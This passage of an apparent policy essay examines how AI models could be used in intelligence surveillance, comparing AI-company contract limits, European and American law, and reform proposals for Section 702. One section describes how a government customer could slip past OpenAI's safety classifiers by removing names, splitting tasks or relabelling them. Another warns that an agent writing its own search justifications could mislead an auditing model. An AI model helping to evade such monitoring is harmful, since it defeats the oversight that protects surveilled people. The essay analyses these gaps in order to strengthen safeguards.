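None of these contracts covers Selim. Amodei's statement presented Anthropic's work for the intelligence agencies as part of defending democracies, rather than treating foreign intelligence as a regrettable exception. Anthropic's position therefore permits summarizing the mail of 300,000 foreigners, and would permit the same for 30 million.

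The usual defense of this difference is that a government has special duties to its own citizens, but that doesn't apply easily to a company like Anthropic, which sells to people in many countries. Its public policy protects "a person" of any nationality, and Selim loses that protection only because the customer is a government agency. A better defense is that an AI company has no workable way to judge foreign intelligence case by case, while an agency at least answers to courts and Congress. That is a reason to permit foreign intelligence work, but not a reason to set no conditions on it. Anthropic could, for example, require an agency to have a written reason for every foreigner whose file Claude reads. Section 702 already requires one for each target, but Executive Order 12333 allows bulk collection without one.

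Some of the wording also excludes people inside the country. A Portuguese student in Ohio isn't a U.S. person, so OpenAI's March clause doesn't protect the student from monitoring there. The phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" probably doesn't either. Google's reported phrase, "domestic mass surveillance", covers people by location, so it includes the student and is the broadest of the three in that respect.

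### Checking use on classified networks

A ban helps only if the company can find out when a customer breaks it, which is difficult on classified networks. An Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the Maduro raid, which suggests that the company couldn't see this itself. Google employees who opposed their company's deal with the Pentagon warned that harmful uses might happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", in a letter quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Meta has given up more control by releasing its Llama models for download, because an agency that runs one on its own servers sends Meta nothing to check.

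OpenAI has tried hardest to keep some view of how its models are used. They run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls, including classifiers, which are programs that flag requests that appear to break a rule. Engineers with security clearances work with the department, and cleared safety researchers can take part. OpenAI believes this lets it verify independently that nobody violates its limits. This is better than relying on a usage policy alone.

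A classifier receives only the text that the customer sends. A request to summarize a file and list the person's associates looks much the same whether the file came from Section 702 collection or a data broker, and whether the person lives in Istanbul or Columbus. The customer can also remove names, split one project into thousands of small requests, or describe the task as fraud detection. To check more, OpenAI would need to know where the data came from and what legal authority the agency was using, and agencies guard that information closely.

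False alarms also create a lot of work. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of 300,000 legitimate summaries, cleared staff would have to review 3,000 of them, possibly without permission to open the files. OpenAI could cheaply use another model to do the checking, but someone at the company would still have to challenge the Pentagon over a classified operation that they couldn't discuss publicly. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messaging about its amended deal only raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

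OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to end the contract. Federal contractors usually can't stop work just because the government breaches an agreement, so this remedy depends on terms that OpenAI hasn't published. A company could also have its software refuse prohibited requests. But Google must reportedly help change its filters on request, and the D.C. Circuit's decision makes refusal riskier for every supplier. In her dissent, Henderson wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses a supply chain risk once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Unless the full court changes that reading, a company that blocks its model because the Pentagon broke a surveillance clause could be designated a supply chain risk for enforcing the clause.

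## How European law draws the lines

European courts let governments intercept messages in bulk but regulate what agencies do with them afterwards, and they extend some of that protection to foreigners. American law protects Selim mainly when an agency chooses him as a target, and contracts with AI companies don't protect him.

### Four stages of intrusion

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not part of the European Union, enforces the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including Britain and Turkey. After Snowden's disclosures, journalists and campaign groups complained to the court about bulk interception by GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The British government argued that the only meaningful intrusion came when GCHQ selected messages for examination.

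In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court rejected this argument and divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts messages in bulk and stores them for a time.
2. It applies search terms, mostly by machine. These can be "strong selectors", such as Selim's email address, or more complex queries.
3. Analysts examine the messages that the search returned.
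4. The agency keeps the results, uses them in reports and may share them with other governments.

The Convention's right to private life applies at every stage, and the intrusion grows with each one. Intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly serious intrusion. The need for safeguards is greatest at the last stage.

The court therefore accepted bulk interception in principle, holding that states facing terrorism and cyberattacks have wide discretion to use it. It didn't require reasonable suspicion, a test better suited to criminal investigations, but it did require "end-to-end safeguards". Agencies must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, a body independent of the executive must approve the operation at the outset, and independent overseers must supervise it and review it afterwards. National law must also clearly define the procedures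 for selecting, examining and using the messages.

The European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021) lists three defects in the British system. A minister approved the warrants, warrant applications didn't give the categories of search terms, and search terms tied to a particular person didn't need prior approval. The court ruled only on a law from 2000, which Britain had already replaced.

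Section 702 would meet some of these requirements, because the FISC approves the program and NSA analysts review each target before collection. The European court requires only internal approval for a search term such as Selim's address. A separate opinion published with the judgment called choosing such terms without independent approval "particularly problematic". The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) argued that the court no longer treats access to data as a separate intrusion. If examining data is only a later stage of one continuous process, an agency might not need new approval when it replaces its analysts with a model.

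### When a model does the examining

The court described the third stage as the first time an analyst examines the messages. It expected machines to carry out the second stage and people the third, so a model that reads the messages could count as part of either. A government would prefer to place it in the second. It could say that the model is only a better filter and that privacy suffers when a person sees the result, much as Posner argued about the NSA.

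The court's wording favors the third. It said the need for safeguards is highest "where information about a particular person will be analysed" or where an analyst examines the content of messages. The first condition doesn't mention a human. The court also held that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards, and that it doesn't matter if only a computer can make the stored data intelligible. When a model writes a page about Dana, the agency has analyzed information about a particular person, whether or not anyone opens her emails. This is an inference, since the case didn't involve language models, but it is a more natural reading than the government's.

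Even so, the approval rule leaves a gap, because it applies to search terms linked to an identifiable person. If an analyst asks a model who helps Selim, the analyst has entered only Selim's name, so Dana's profile would need no approval of its own. The American query rules have the same problem.

AI also undermines the court's decision not to require agencies to list every search term when they apply for a warrant. The court made that concession because there are so many terms and analysts need to change them. Software could now record each term, draft the reason for it and check the reason against the evidence, so a complete list is less burdensome than it was in 2021.

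### Foreigners' rights in Germany

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepts foreign communications in bulk. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists challenged the law that governed this. They argued that blanket surveillance could also catch German reporters working with colleagues abroad, according to PBS's *German court nixes law allowing foreign telecom monitoring*.

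In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court held that basic rights bind the German state beyond German territory. The constitution's protections for private telecommunications and the press therefore cover foreigners in other countries, although they can differ from those people in Germany get. This is nearly the opposite of *Verdugo-Urquidez*, because the German judges asked whether the German state was doing the searching rather than whether the person searched belonged to the national community, as the American justices had.

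The court didn't ban the surveillance, but gave lawmakers until the end of 2021 to rewrite the law. A Bundestag paper on the case records criticisms that independent oversight was inadequate and that the BND had no clear duty to check how foreign agencies would treat the data it gave them. The court also told lawmakers they might have to regulate the algorithms used in the analysis so that overseers could check them.

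A new BND law took effect in January 2022. It created an Independent Control Council. The council's judicial arm, made up of six experienced federal judges, reviews surveillance orders before they take effect. The law generally requires the BND to use search terms when it collects the content of messages, and it protects journalists' and lawyers' confidential relationships. It gives EU citizens more protection than other foreigners, so an Austrian freight broker in Vienna would be better protected than Selim.

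The law also sets a numerical cap, which is rare in this field. The BND may intercept no more than 30 percent of the transmission capacity of the world's telecommunications networks. This cap is very loose. For comparison, the NSA said in 2013 that it touched 1.6 percent of internet traffic, though that is a different measure. The cap also doesn't limit how many people the BND examines within its share.

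In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Strasbourg court similarly let two men living in Florida and Berlin bring complaints against Britain, because any interception and examination of their messages by British agencies would have taken place in Britain. By that reasoning, Selim could also complain about GCHQ from Istanbul.

### Britain's bulk warrants

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets British agencies seek bulk warrants to intercept messages, obtain communications records from companies and hack devices. It also provides warrants for bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The *Independent Review the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) describes the act's new requirement that independent Judicial Commissioners approve certain kinds of warrants. A minister still decides first, but the requirement addressed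 the most basic of the three defects. Because of the ruling, the commissioners' office now also approves in advance any search of bulk material that aims to identify confidential journalistic material or sources.

Britain also has a version of the warrant that American reformers want. If Dana lived in Leeds instead of Ohio, a GCHQ analyst would need a separate warrant to pick her messages out of the bulk collection and examine them. The requirement covers the content of messages but not metadata. It depends on location, so it would protect a Portuguese student in Leeds but not a British citizen in Ohio. It applies when the selection criteria relate to a person known to be in the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man), so asking a model about Selim's helpers would probably not trigger it.

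The UK Parliament loosened the rules on datasets in 2024. The aim, according to the government's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* impact assessment, was to make the intelligence agencies more agile. The agencies had said the existing safeguards made it too hard to use public data, including for training AI models. A new category covers datasets in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". Agencies decide what belongs there based on factors including the kind of data, whether people made it public themselves and how widely known it is. Once a Judicial Commissioner has approved a category of such datasets, an agency can add another dataset to it without returning to the Commissioner.

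That is sensible for an encyclopedia or a company register, but the test applies to one dataset at a time. Dana's property records, her company's website and her public posts might each pass. A model that combined them could still produce a profile of her money troubles and protest plans, which the test does not cover.

### What the oversight bodies have found

As a first step in overseeing AI, inspectors at Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) now use a framework to identify which uses of it the office should oversee, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The commissioner, Brian Leveson, listed the growing use of AI among the office's new challenges. IPCO's budget for 2025–26 had fallen by about 4 percent, while applications for communications data had risen 31.5 percent from 2020 to 2024.

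The office's advisers have gone into more detail. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) is a list of questions for anyone building or using a model. Several of them fit intelligence analysis closely:

- Is there too much data, or does it arrive too fast, for people to inspect it?
- Do a model's results feed into another model, or into the data for future collection, without a person intervening?
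- If a result triggers further collection, does a person make the judgment?

The panel asks whether human inspection is feasible and whether it is kept to a minimum, since having a person read someone's data is an intrusion as well as a safeguard. American officials who promise that a person will always check the output rarely mention this intrusion. However, the panel's list isn't the legal test of proportionality, and the panel can't bind the commissioners.

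The CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch civilian service AIVD and the military service MIVD, investigated their bulk datasets, such as subscriber registers and airline passenger records. In its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), it warned that AI could make these datasets both more useful and more intrusive. It found that some staff had access to restricted data without authorization, but in the datasets it studied closely, it found nothing improper about how the services used the data. Staff kept the intrusion to a minimum by looking up particular details, such as who a phone number belonged to, instead of examining everything. That justification would no longer apply if an AI model read whole datasets.

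The CTIVD's explanation of "bulk" has the same weakness. A dataset is bulk if most of the people in it are of no interest to the services and it is so large that they can't practicably look at all of it. Read literally, this definition depends on how much analysts have time to examine. Once a model can go through millions of records for a few thousand dollars, the largest datasets might stop counting as bulk and lose the protections written for them.

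The CTIVD also found that some departments had unlawfully used bulk datasets to "support" the services' work without following the rules. It gives improving models as an example of such support. Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in* (2026) concluded that the services appear to be training their own AI on people's data. That is plausible, but the CTIVD didn't describe any model the services had trained this way. In September 2025, the CTIVD had announced a separate study of AI and automated analysis at both services. Its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes the study as a survey of uses and risks that will help the CTIVD decide whether to investigate their lawfulness.

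In *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), Dutch ministers accepted most of the recommendations on bulk data. They agreed that the exception for supporting uses had no basis in law and promised better records of who opens which data. But they refused to write criteria for judging datasets in combination, arguing that almost every dataset can be combined with others, so even harmless ones would end up under heavy restrictions. That is a real difficulty, but when a model does the analysis, most of the intrusion comes from combining datasets. The ministers also held that leaked or purchased data can sometimes count as publicly accessible.

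In the Netherlands, an independent commission, the TIB, reviews the intelligence services' requests to use their most intrusive powers before they act. It handled 4,615 requests in 2025. Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a submission to parliament, points out that a temporary law ended the TIB's review of automated analysis for one type of bulk data. The government is using that law as the model for a permanent one. The institute adds that current law has no stronger safeguards for more powerful analysis techniques.

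### Where the AI Act stops

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't fill these gaps, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption covers contractors as well as agencies. If the BND used a model to rank Selim's contacts, neither the act's bans nor its requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight would apply.

A police force that did the same thing would face all of these. The act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It classifies most other police profiling in criminal investigations as high-risk, so the testing and oversight requirements apply. The act also covers a system built for intelligence work if the police later use it, and a company that sells one system to both intelligence agencies and the police has to meet the act's requirements.

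The dispute is over work that is both law enforcement and national security. A planned bombing is a crime and a threat to national security, and in Ireland the national police also do the work of a domestic security service. Digital rights groups opposed a blanket exemption for national security because governments could escape the rules by calling their work national security. Member states answered that the EU treaty makes national security their sole responsibility.

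In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered French rules that made telecom companies run automated analysis on their customers' traffic and location data to detect terrorism. The court held that EU law applies when a government compels companies to process data, even for national security. It allowed such analysis only during a serious threat that is present or foreseeable, for a limited time and with review by a court or independent body. A person must also re-examine each match before the authorities act on it, for instance by collecting that individual's data. These limits come close to regulating machine reading, but they don't cover an agency that intercepts messages itself.

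Germany's constitutional court went further in a ruling on police powers. In February 2023 it struck down Hamburg's rules on automated police data analysis and ordered Hesse, which used Palantir software, to rewrite its own. It held that analyzing data can intrude on people's rights separately from collecting it, because linking lawfully stored records can reveal things that no single record shows. The more a system can reveal, the stronger the grounds the police need to use it. This principle resolves the Dutch ministers' objection because it restricts the analysis without restricting harmless datasets.

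### Data that crosses the Atlantic

European law also affects American surveillance through trade. Companies may freely send personal data from the EU only to countries whose data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Court of Justice struck down two data-transfer agreements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. In the 2020 case, *Schrems II*, it found that Section 702 didn't limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court.

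The current agreement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and depends on Executive Order 14086. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it in court, arguing that the order's complaints court wasn't independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. It held that judicial review after the fact was enough and judged American law as it stood in 2023. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier agreements.

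In 2023 the Commission counted on PCLOB to review the complaints system, but PCLOB has since shrunk to a single member. The Commission can suspend the agreement if protection deteriorates. If an executive order replaced Section 702, the Commission would have to assess a program without the FISC's yearly review. The threat of suspension helps Selim's cousin in Munich but not Selim, because the agreement protects data that comes from Europe.

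### Is analysis itself regulated?

| System | Rule on analysis | Whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Section 702 | Regulates searches, but sets few limits on reading | Everyone, with extra rules for U.S. persons |
| European Court of Human Rights | Requires the strongest safeguards at this stage | Anyone whose messages a member state intercepts or examines on its territory |
| German foreign intelligence | Judges review surveillance orders in advance | Foreigners abroad, with more protection for EU citizens |
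| Britain | Examining bulk material must be necessary and proportionate | Everyone, with a separate warrant for the messages of people in Britain |
| Netherlands | Restricts who may open bulk datasets, and for what purpose | Anyone in the data |
| EU AI Act | Regulates police use but exempts intelligence agencies | People in the EU |

European principles are better suited than American ones to surveillance in which AI can easily analyze each person, because they treat examining someone's data as an intrusion in itself and don't depend on citizenship. Europe's detailed rules differ less from America's, since most of them still assume that an analyst starts with a search term.

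If an analyst told an AI model to read everything collected this week and report what matters, the limits would depend on the legal system. Under Section 702, the instruction may not count as a query. In Germany, the model would generally see only messages that the BND's search terms had already picked out. British law would require the instruction to fit a purpose listed in the warrant, but the extra warrant for people in Britain might not be necessary because the instruction names nobody. Before the European Court of Human Rights, the government would have to show that its law clearly provided for this kind of examination and that someone independent supervised it.

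The Strasbourg court also requires a remedy for anyone who suspects that an agency intercepted their messages, even if the agency never tells them. By contrast, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their messages.

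## Rules that could still limit surveillance when analysis is cheap

American courts rarely hear challenges to Section 702 surveillance, so new limits on it will mostly have to come from Congress. The court authorization that keeps collection going expires on March 17, 2027, which gives Congress a deadline. In 2026, members argued mainly about whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans.

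### The lapse and the renewal fight

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 until April 20, 2026. Days before that date, lawmakers from both parties held out overnight for a warrant requirement, and Congress extended the law by only ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026). A second short extension ran to June 12.

Seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan renewal deal (Bullis 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). President Trump then made renewal harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Sledge writes that Democratic support for the law collapsed as a result. On June 11 the House rejected an extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, with 198 votes for and 218 against. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it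 (DeCamp 2026, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*). One of the 19, Thomas Massie, wrote that Republicans would pass the bill if it included a warrant requirement for citizens.

The law expired the next day, but collection continued under the authorization the FISC had granted in March. The Congressional Research Service explains that email companies would find it difficult to stop cooperating, as some commentators suggested they might, because existing directives stay in force until they expire, the companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and the FISC can hold a company in contempt. The court had also ruled in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, that it could still enforce directives issued under that law.

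The repeal covered all of Title VII of FISA, so it also removed protections such as the requirement for a court order to target Americans abroad. Once existing orders run out, the government may need only the Attorney General's approval to target them.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and supporters of the program tried to renew it before the new Congress arrived. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress would pass "a very different 702" in early 2027. *Jim Himes Betrays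 Dems by Endorsing Trump’s Surveillance Agenda* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, quotes him as preferring to "take the win that's on the table".

Opponents want to wait for the same reason. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. On November 12, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill, according to *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). As of December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed the defense bill's final text as something to watch.

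The officials' warning is a good reason to avoid a gap in March, but Congress could do that with another short extension rather than a long renewal without debate.

Congress has several bills to choose from. H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged. S. 3893 would require warrants and narrow the definition of the companies that must help. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Wyden and Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2023, would require warrants for searches about Americans and limit purchases of their data.

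The table compares these and other proposals. The third column matters most because a rule that worked only when reading was expensive will stop working once AI makes it cheap.

| Rule | What it limits | Does it hold if analysis is nearly free? | Cost to intelligence work | Who could check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warrant for U.S. person queries | Searches that name an American | Only if it also covers answers about Americans | Delay, and some lost searches | FISC judges |
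| Warrant to buy Americans' data | What an agency has to analyze | Yes | Loss of data that others can still buy | Inspectors with access to contracts |
| Counting people examined | Nothing directly | Yes, as a measure | Low | Justice Department auditors |
| Logging AI operations | Nothing directly | Yes | Low, unless every step needs a written reason | Auditors using software |
| Cap on selectors | The number of foreigners watched | Yes | Lost targets, especially in a crisis | The FISC |
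| Limits on use and retention | What an agency does with information, and for how long | Yes, if summaries expire too | Loss of old clues | Judges and inspectors, with difficulty |
| Telling the FISC about AI systems | Nothing directly | Yes | Paperwork | The court and its advisers |

### Warrants to search for Americans

A warrant amendment that failed in the House on a 212–212 tie in April 2024 would have required an FBI agent to show a judge probable cause before searching the stored messages for Dana's address.

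Opponents of a warrant requirement have a serious case. PCLOB gives the example of a phone that US forces find on a battlefield, containing numbers that might belong to plotters or to people of no interest. An analyst can check all the numbers against Section 702 data at once, but couldn't show probable cause for any of them. Applying for a warrant also takes time, and a plot might go ahead while lawyers write the application.

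Opponents add that the existing rules are working. Nearly all of the FBI's searches for Americans now comply with them, and PCLOB found no reported case since the 2024 law of an improper search solely for evidence of an ordinary crime. PCLOB's staff worry that agents are now forgoing justified searches. The Justice Department suggested that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline for simple mistakes may be discouraging them. Compliance also affects the bonuses of FBI field office leaders. If agents already avoid searches that need a supervisor's approval, they would probably avoid more if a judge had to approve them.

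The compliance argument proves little, because agents can follow a rule perfectly even when it is too weak. The evidence that agents avoid useful searches is anecdotal, and neither the Justice Department nor the FBI has systematically studied why the number of searches fell. The argument about delay supports an exception for emergencies, which the current approval rule already has.

Phone numbers are a harder case, but a warrant could be required to open the search results instead of to run the search. The agent would learn which numbers appear in the data, and would need a warrant only to read what an American wrote.

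That version would also take much less work. The FBI used 7,413 U.S. person terms in 2025, or 6,627 excluding those about victims. If each of the 6,627 needed a warrant that took 100 hours to prepare, the work would occupy about 330 people full time, and the FISC would have to handle 24 times as many orders as the 278 it issued under FISA's probable-cause provisions in 2025. These estimates are too high, since Dana might have an email address and two phone numbers that one warrant could cover. If one search in 20 found messages, and only those searches needed a warrant, the FBI would need about 330 warrants and 17 people.

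Cheap analysis creates a bigger problem for the warrant rule. Agents can use a model to learn what Dana wrote without entering her name, so a rule that covered only searches for her name would encourage them to ask questions that leave it out.

The rule would work only if it covered the answer as well as the search term. If an analyst asked who helps Selim, the software could refer to Dana as "U.S. person 1", as intelligence reports already do, and withhold her messages until a judge approved. Masking names is imperfect, because "the sales manager of a valve company in Ohio" identifies her almost as well. But the analyst would at least have to ask permission before getting a full profile.

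### Warrants to buy data

In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 for a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it.

This rule limits surveillance better than most when analysis is cheap, because it applies before an agency has data to analyze. An agency can't use a model to analyze the location records of a million people in Ohio if it doesn't have those records. The rule wouldn't cover Selim's phone, because the bills protect only people in the United States and Americans abroad.

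If a ban covered only the purchase of data, an agency could buy conclusions instead. A contractor could keep the location records, run its own model and tell the agency only that a named person visits a lawyer on Thursdays. The ban should therefore cover paying for access to the data or for conclusions about identifiable people. It should also cover data that an agency gets from another agency, which is how the Defense Intelligence Agency got its location data.

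Limits on government purchases of Americans' records would hamper intelligence work. Foreign governments and advertisers could still buy the records. Some datasets mix Americans with foreigners, so vendors would have to filter them before selling to the government, and some would do it badly. Investigators looking for a missing person would need an emergency exception.

Inspectors could check compliance with a rule on purchases fairly easily because purchases leave contracts and invoices, while a search of stored messages leaves a record only if the software logs it.

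### Counting people and logging what the AI does

The FBI's published number counts unique search terms, and judges have treated it as a measure of privacy. In April 2024, the FISC wrote that the fall in U.S. person queries "alone indicates" that the FBI's practices had become less intrusive, in a passage PCLOB quotes.

That was a reasonable inference when an agent had to search for Dana to find out about her. Suppose that next year the FBI runs 1,000 searches that name Americans and 50,000 AI requests that name only foreigners. If each request describes four Americans, the FBI gets 200,000 descriptions of Americans, while its published number falls by about 87 percent. The real number happened to fall by the same percentage from 2023 to 2025.

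A better statistic would count the identifiable Americans about whom a system gave someone information. The page on Dana would add one to the total, whether the analyst asked about her or about Selim. Building a search index would add nothing, so the total wouldn't be inflated as it would under Restore the Fourth's proposal. This statistic would also address the agencies' usual objection that counting Americans would require them to investigate people's nationality. It would cover only people the system had already described, and agencies could report a separate total for those of unknown nationality.

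A count gives Congress and the court a number that rises when more people are examined, which the current statistic may not do. The count doesn't stop anyone from profiling Dana.

The count depends on logs. Every time a model searches, summarizes or ranks stored messages, the software should record who asked, the instructions, which messages the model received and its output. If each entry took 5,000 tokens, a million entries would fit on a phone. The log should point to the messages instead of copying them, or it would become a second archive of Dana's mail that remained after the first was deleted.

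Some reformers would go further and require each operation to meet the three-part test as a separate query. An AI agent might run 200 searches to answer one question about Selim. If an analyst spent ten minutes justifying each search, the paperwork would take about 33 hours, and nobody would use the agent. The analyst could let the model write the justifications instead, but then they would be worth very little.

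The FBI's rules for batch searches let an agent run many searches under one written justification, but each search must meet the test independently, and the agent needs approval beforehand. Rules for AI requests could work similarly. The analyst would justify the task once, the software would log every step, and a lawyer would have to approve any step that singled out an American.

### What seven auditors can check

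Each U.S. person query needs approval beforehand and now also gets two checks afterwards. The FBI's seven-person audit office does one, and the Justice Department has 180 days to do the other.

The 7,413 queries in 2025 averaged about 143 a week, or 20 per auditor. The FBI doesn't publish how long a review takes. If each takes half an hour, the office would spend about 72 hours a week on these queries, a quarter of its working time, which would leave time for its other reviews.

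At the same pace, seven auditors working on nothing else could review about 29,000 queries a year, half the number the FBI ran in 2023.

One million queries a year would be about 19,200 a week. Reviewing them would take 240 auditors, and the seven auditors would have 52 seconds per query. The FBI could easily reach a million queries if it used AI agents. If an agent ran 50 searches for Americans to answer each request, it would take only 20,000 requests a year, or about 80 per working day.

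A model could do the first review. If each record were 2,000 tokens long, reading a million of them would cost about $2,000 at $1 per million tokens. Suppose 0.7 percent of the queries broke the three-part test, which was the failure rate in the year after the 2024 law. If the model caught 95 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would flag about 1.7 percent of all queries, and about 40 percent of the flagged queries would be real violations.

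| | Number of queries |
| --- | --- |
| Bad queries flagged | 6,650 |
| Good queries flagged | 9,930 |
| Bad queries missed | 350 |

Reviewing the 16,580 flags would take about 8,300 hours a year, which seven auditors could manage because they have around 14,500 hours between them. About 40 percent of the flags would be correct, a much higher share than in the search for plotters, because broken rules are much more common than plots.

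Having a model check records every night would also be faster. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29 percent of the FBI queries that the Justice Department reviewed broke the rules, and PCLOB reports that one analyst's misunderstanding was largely responsible. Without that analyst, the rate would have been 1.61 percent. A nightly check could have found the misunderstanding after a few searches.

It is hard to find out which violations the model misses. If auditors checked 1,000 unflagged queries at random and found nothing wrong, they could be reasonably confident only that fewer than about 3,000 bad queries had got through. A better method is to add fake violations to the records and see how many the model flags. With 300 fakes, the office could measure the detection rate to within about three percentage points. This works because auditors can invent realistic violations. An agency would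 find it harder to test a model that looks for terrorists this way, because it can't easily invent realistic examples.

Invented justifications are a bigger danger. If the agent that runs a search also writes the reason for it, the reason will probably seem plausible to another model, especially one from the same company. The auditing model would have to check the reason against the evidence cited for it, and the FBI should use a different model for the audit.

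Automating audits could also lead to more surveillance, because auditing, like approval by a supervisor or lawyer, takes more staff time as the number of searches grows. If each approval takes ten minutes, approving a million searches a year takes about 80 people working full time. If the FBI automated approvals as well, staff time would no longer limit how many Americans it could search for. Congress could let software do the audits but require a person to approve each American before the FBI searches for them.

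### A cap on targets

Congress could also limit the number of targets directly. If the number kept growing at its 2025 rate of 20 percent a year, it would double to about 700,000 by 2029.

A cap on the number of targets would still limit surveillance even if analysis were free. It would make an agency drop its least useful targets before adding new ones, as the shortage of analysts once did. It is also one of the few proposals that would help Selim, an honest freight broker, because an agency would drop targets like him first.

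The cap should apply to selectors, such as email addresses and phone numbers, rather than targets. A company can count as one target, so under a cap on targets, an agency could target a company and collect from 500 employees' accounts. Selectors are also easier to count, because the government can't collect anything without one.

Any cap on the number of targets would be arbitrary, and a war could require thousands of new targets in a week. Congress could let the agencies exceed the cap for 60 days if they told the FISC and the intelligence committees why. A cap might also lead agencies to keep safe, old targets instead of trying uncertain new ones. These are real drawbacks, but the agencies worked under a practical cap for decades.

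A cap wouldn't limit how closely an agency examined the people under it. A model could still read everything Selim's 50 correspondents wrote to him. And a cap set too high has no effect, as with Germany's 30 percent limit on interception.

### Limits on use and retention

Another approach is to accept that agencies will read a great deal but restrict how they use it. The 2024 law bars the FBI, with limited exceptions, from searching Section 702 data solely to find evidence of a crime. Congress could also bar agencies from using the data in tax, immigration or minor criminal cases, regardless of who found it or how.

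Use limits still work well when analysis is cheap, because they restrict what can be done to a person after the analysis. They would protect Dana if a model found in her mail that she had once lied on a customs form. They would interfere little with national security work, since an agency could still use what it found to stop an attack.

It is hard to check whether agencies follow these rules. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration told agents to conceal tips from intelligence sources and recreate the trail of evidence by other means. An agent who learned about the customs form from Section 702 data could pull Dana's paperwork in a "routine" inspection, and she would never know why. With a complete log, an auditor could compare the people AI systems described with the people the government later investigated, and look into any overlap. That comparison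 would involve a lot of sensitive data, so a court or an inspector general should run it, not the agency.

Retention limits reduce the amount of data available to analyze. If Dana writes to Selim at a steady rate, cutting the FBI's five-year limit to one year would remove 80 percent of her messages from the file. Investigators would lose some useful evidence, because an old message can matter when a new name comes up years later. The agencies could keep messages that a human reviewer had marked as foreign intelligence and delete the rest sooner.

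AI makes deletion harder to define. If a model summarizes Dana's emails in 2026 and the FBI deletes the emails in 2032, the summary may survive. Scores, search indexes, and a model the FBI trained on the emails may survive too, and the FBI can't easily remove what the model learned from them. A retention rule should set the same deadline for a message and anything derived from it, and forbid training on messages that an agency would later have to delete. The FBI has already kept tens of millions of records too long because of a coding error, so auditors should test the deletion software instead of relying on the written policy.

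### Telling the court which systems are in use

The FISC can take AI into account only if it knows which systems the agencies use. Questions about the participants filter, for example, took about ten years to reach the court.

Senator Schiff's bill would require a report on every AI system with access to raw FISA data. Congress could also require the government to notify the FISA court before connecting such a system. The notice should cover what the system does, what data it reads, how often it is wrong, and how many Americans it is likely to describe. The court could then approve the system, ask for changes, or limit it to some kinds of data.

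The agencies can fairly object that models change every few months, faster than a court can decide. The rule could treat a new version differently from a new function. An agency would need only to give notice when it replaced a translation model with a better one, but it would need approval to let a translation model rank people.

Disclosure alone doesn't limit surveillance, and it relies on judges who may not understand the technology. FISA lets the court appoint outside advisers with technical expertise, who could ask whether the agency tested the system on real messages or only on clean examples. Members of Congress and some staff may also attend the court's hearings, although PCLOB reports that the current procedures restrict their attendance.

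### The state of the overseers

Congress created PCLOB for much of this work. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, and only Beth Williams was left when the staff published their Section 702 report in April 2026. The board had approved that study in December 2024, while it still had a quorum. A study of AI in the program would be a new project, and a single member may not have the authority to start one.

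The staff's report is useful, and the agencies declassified material for it. But the board had only one member left, so nobody could write a dissent. The 2014 and 2023 reports came from full boards.

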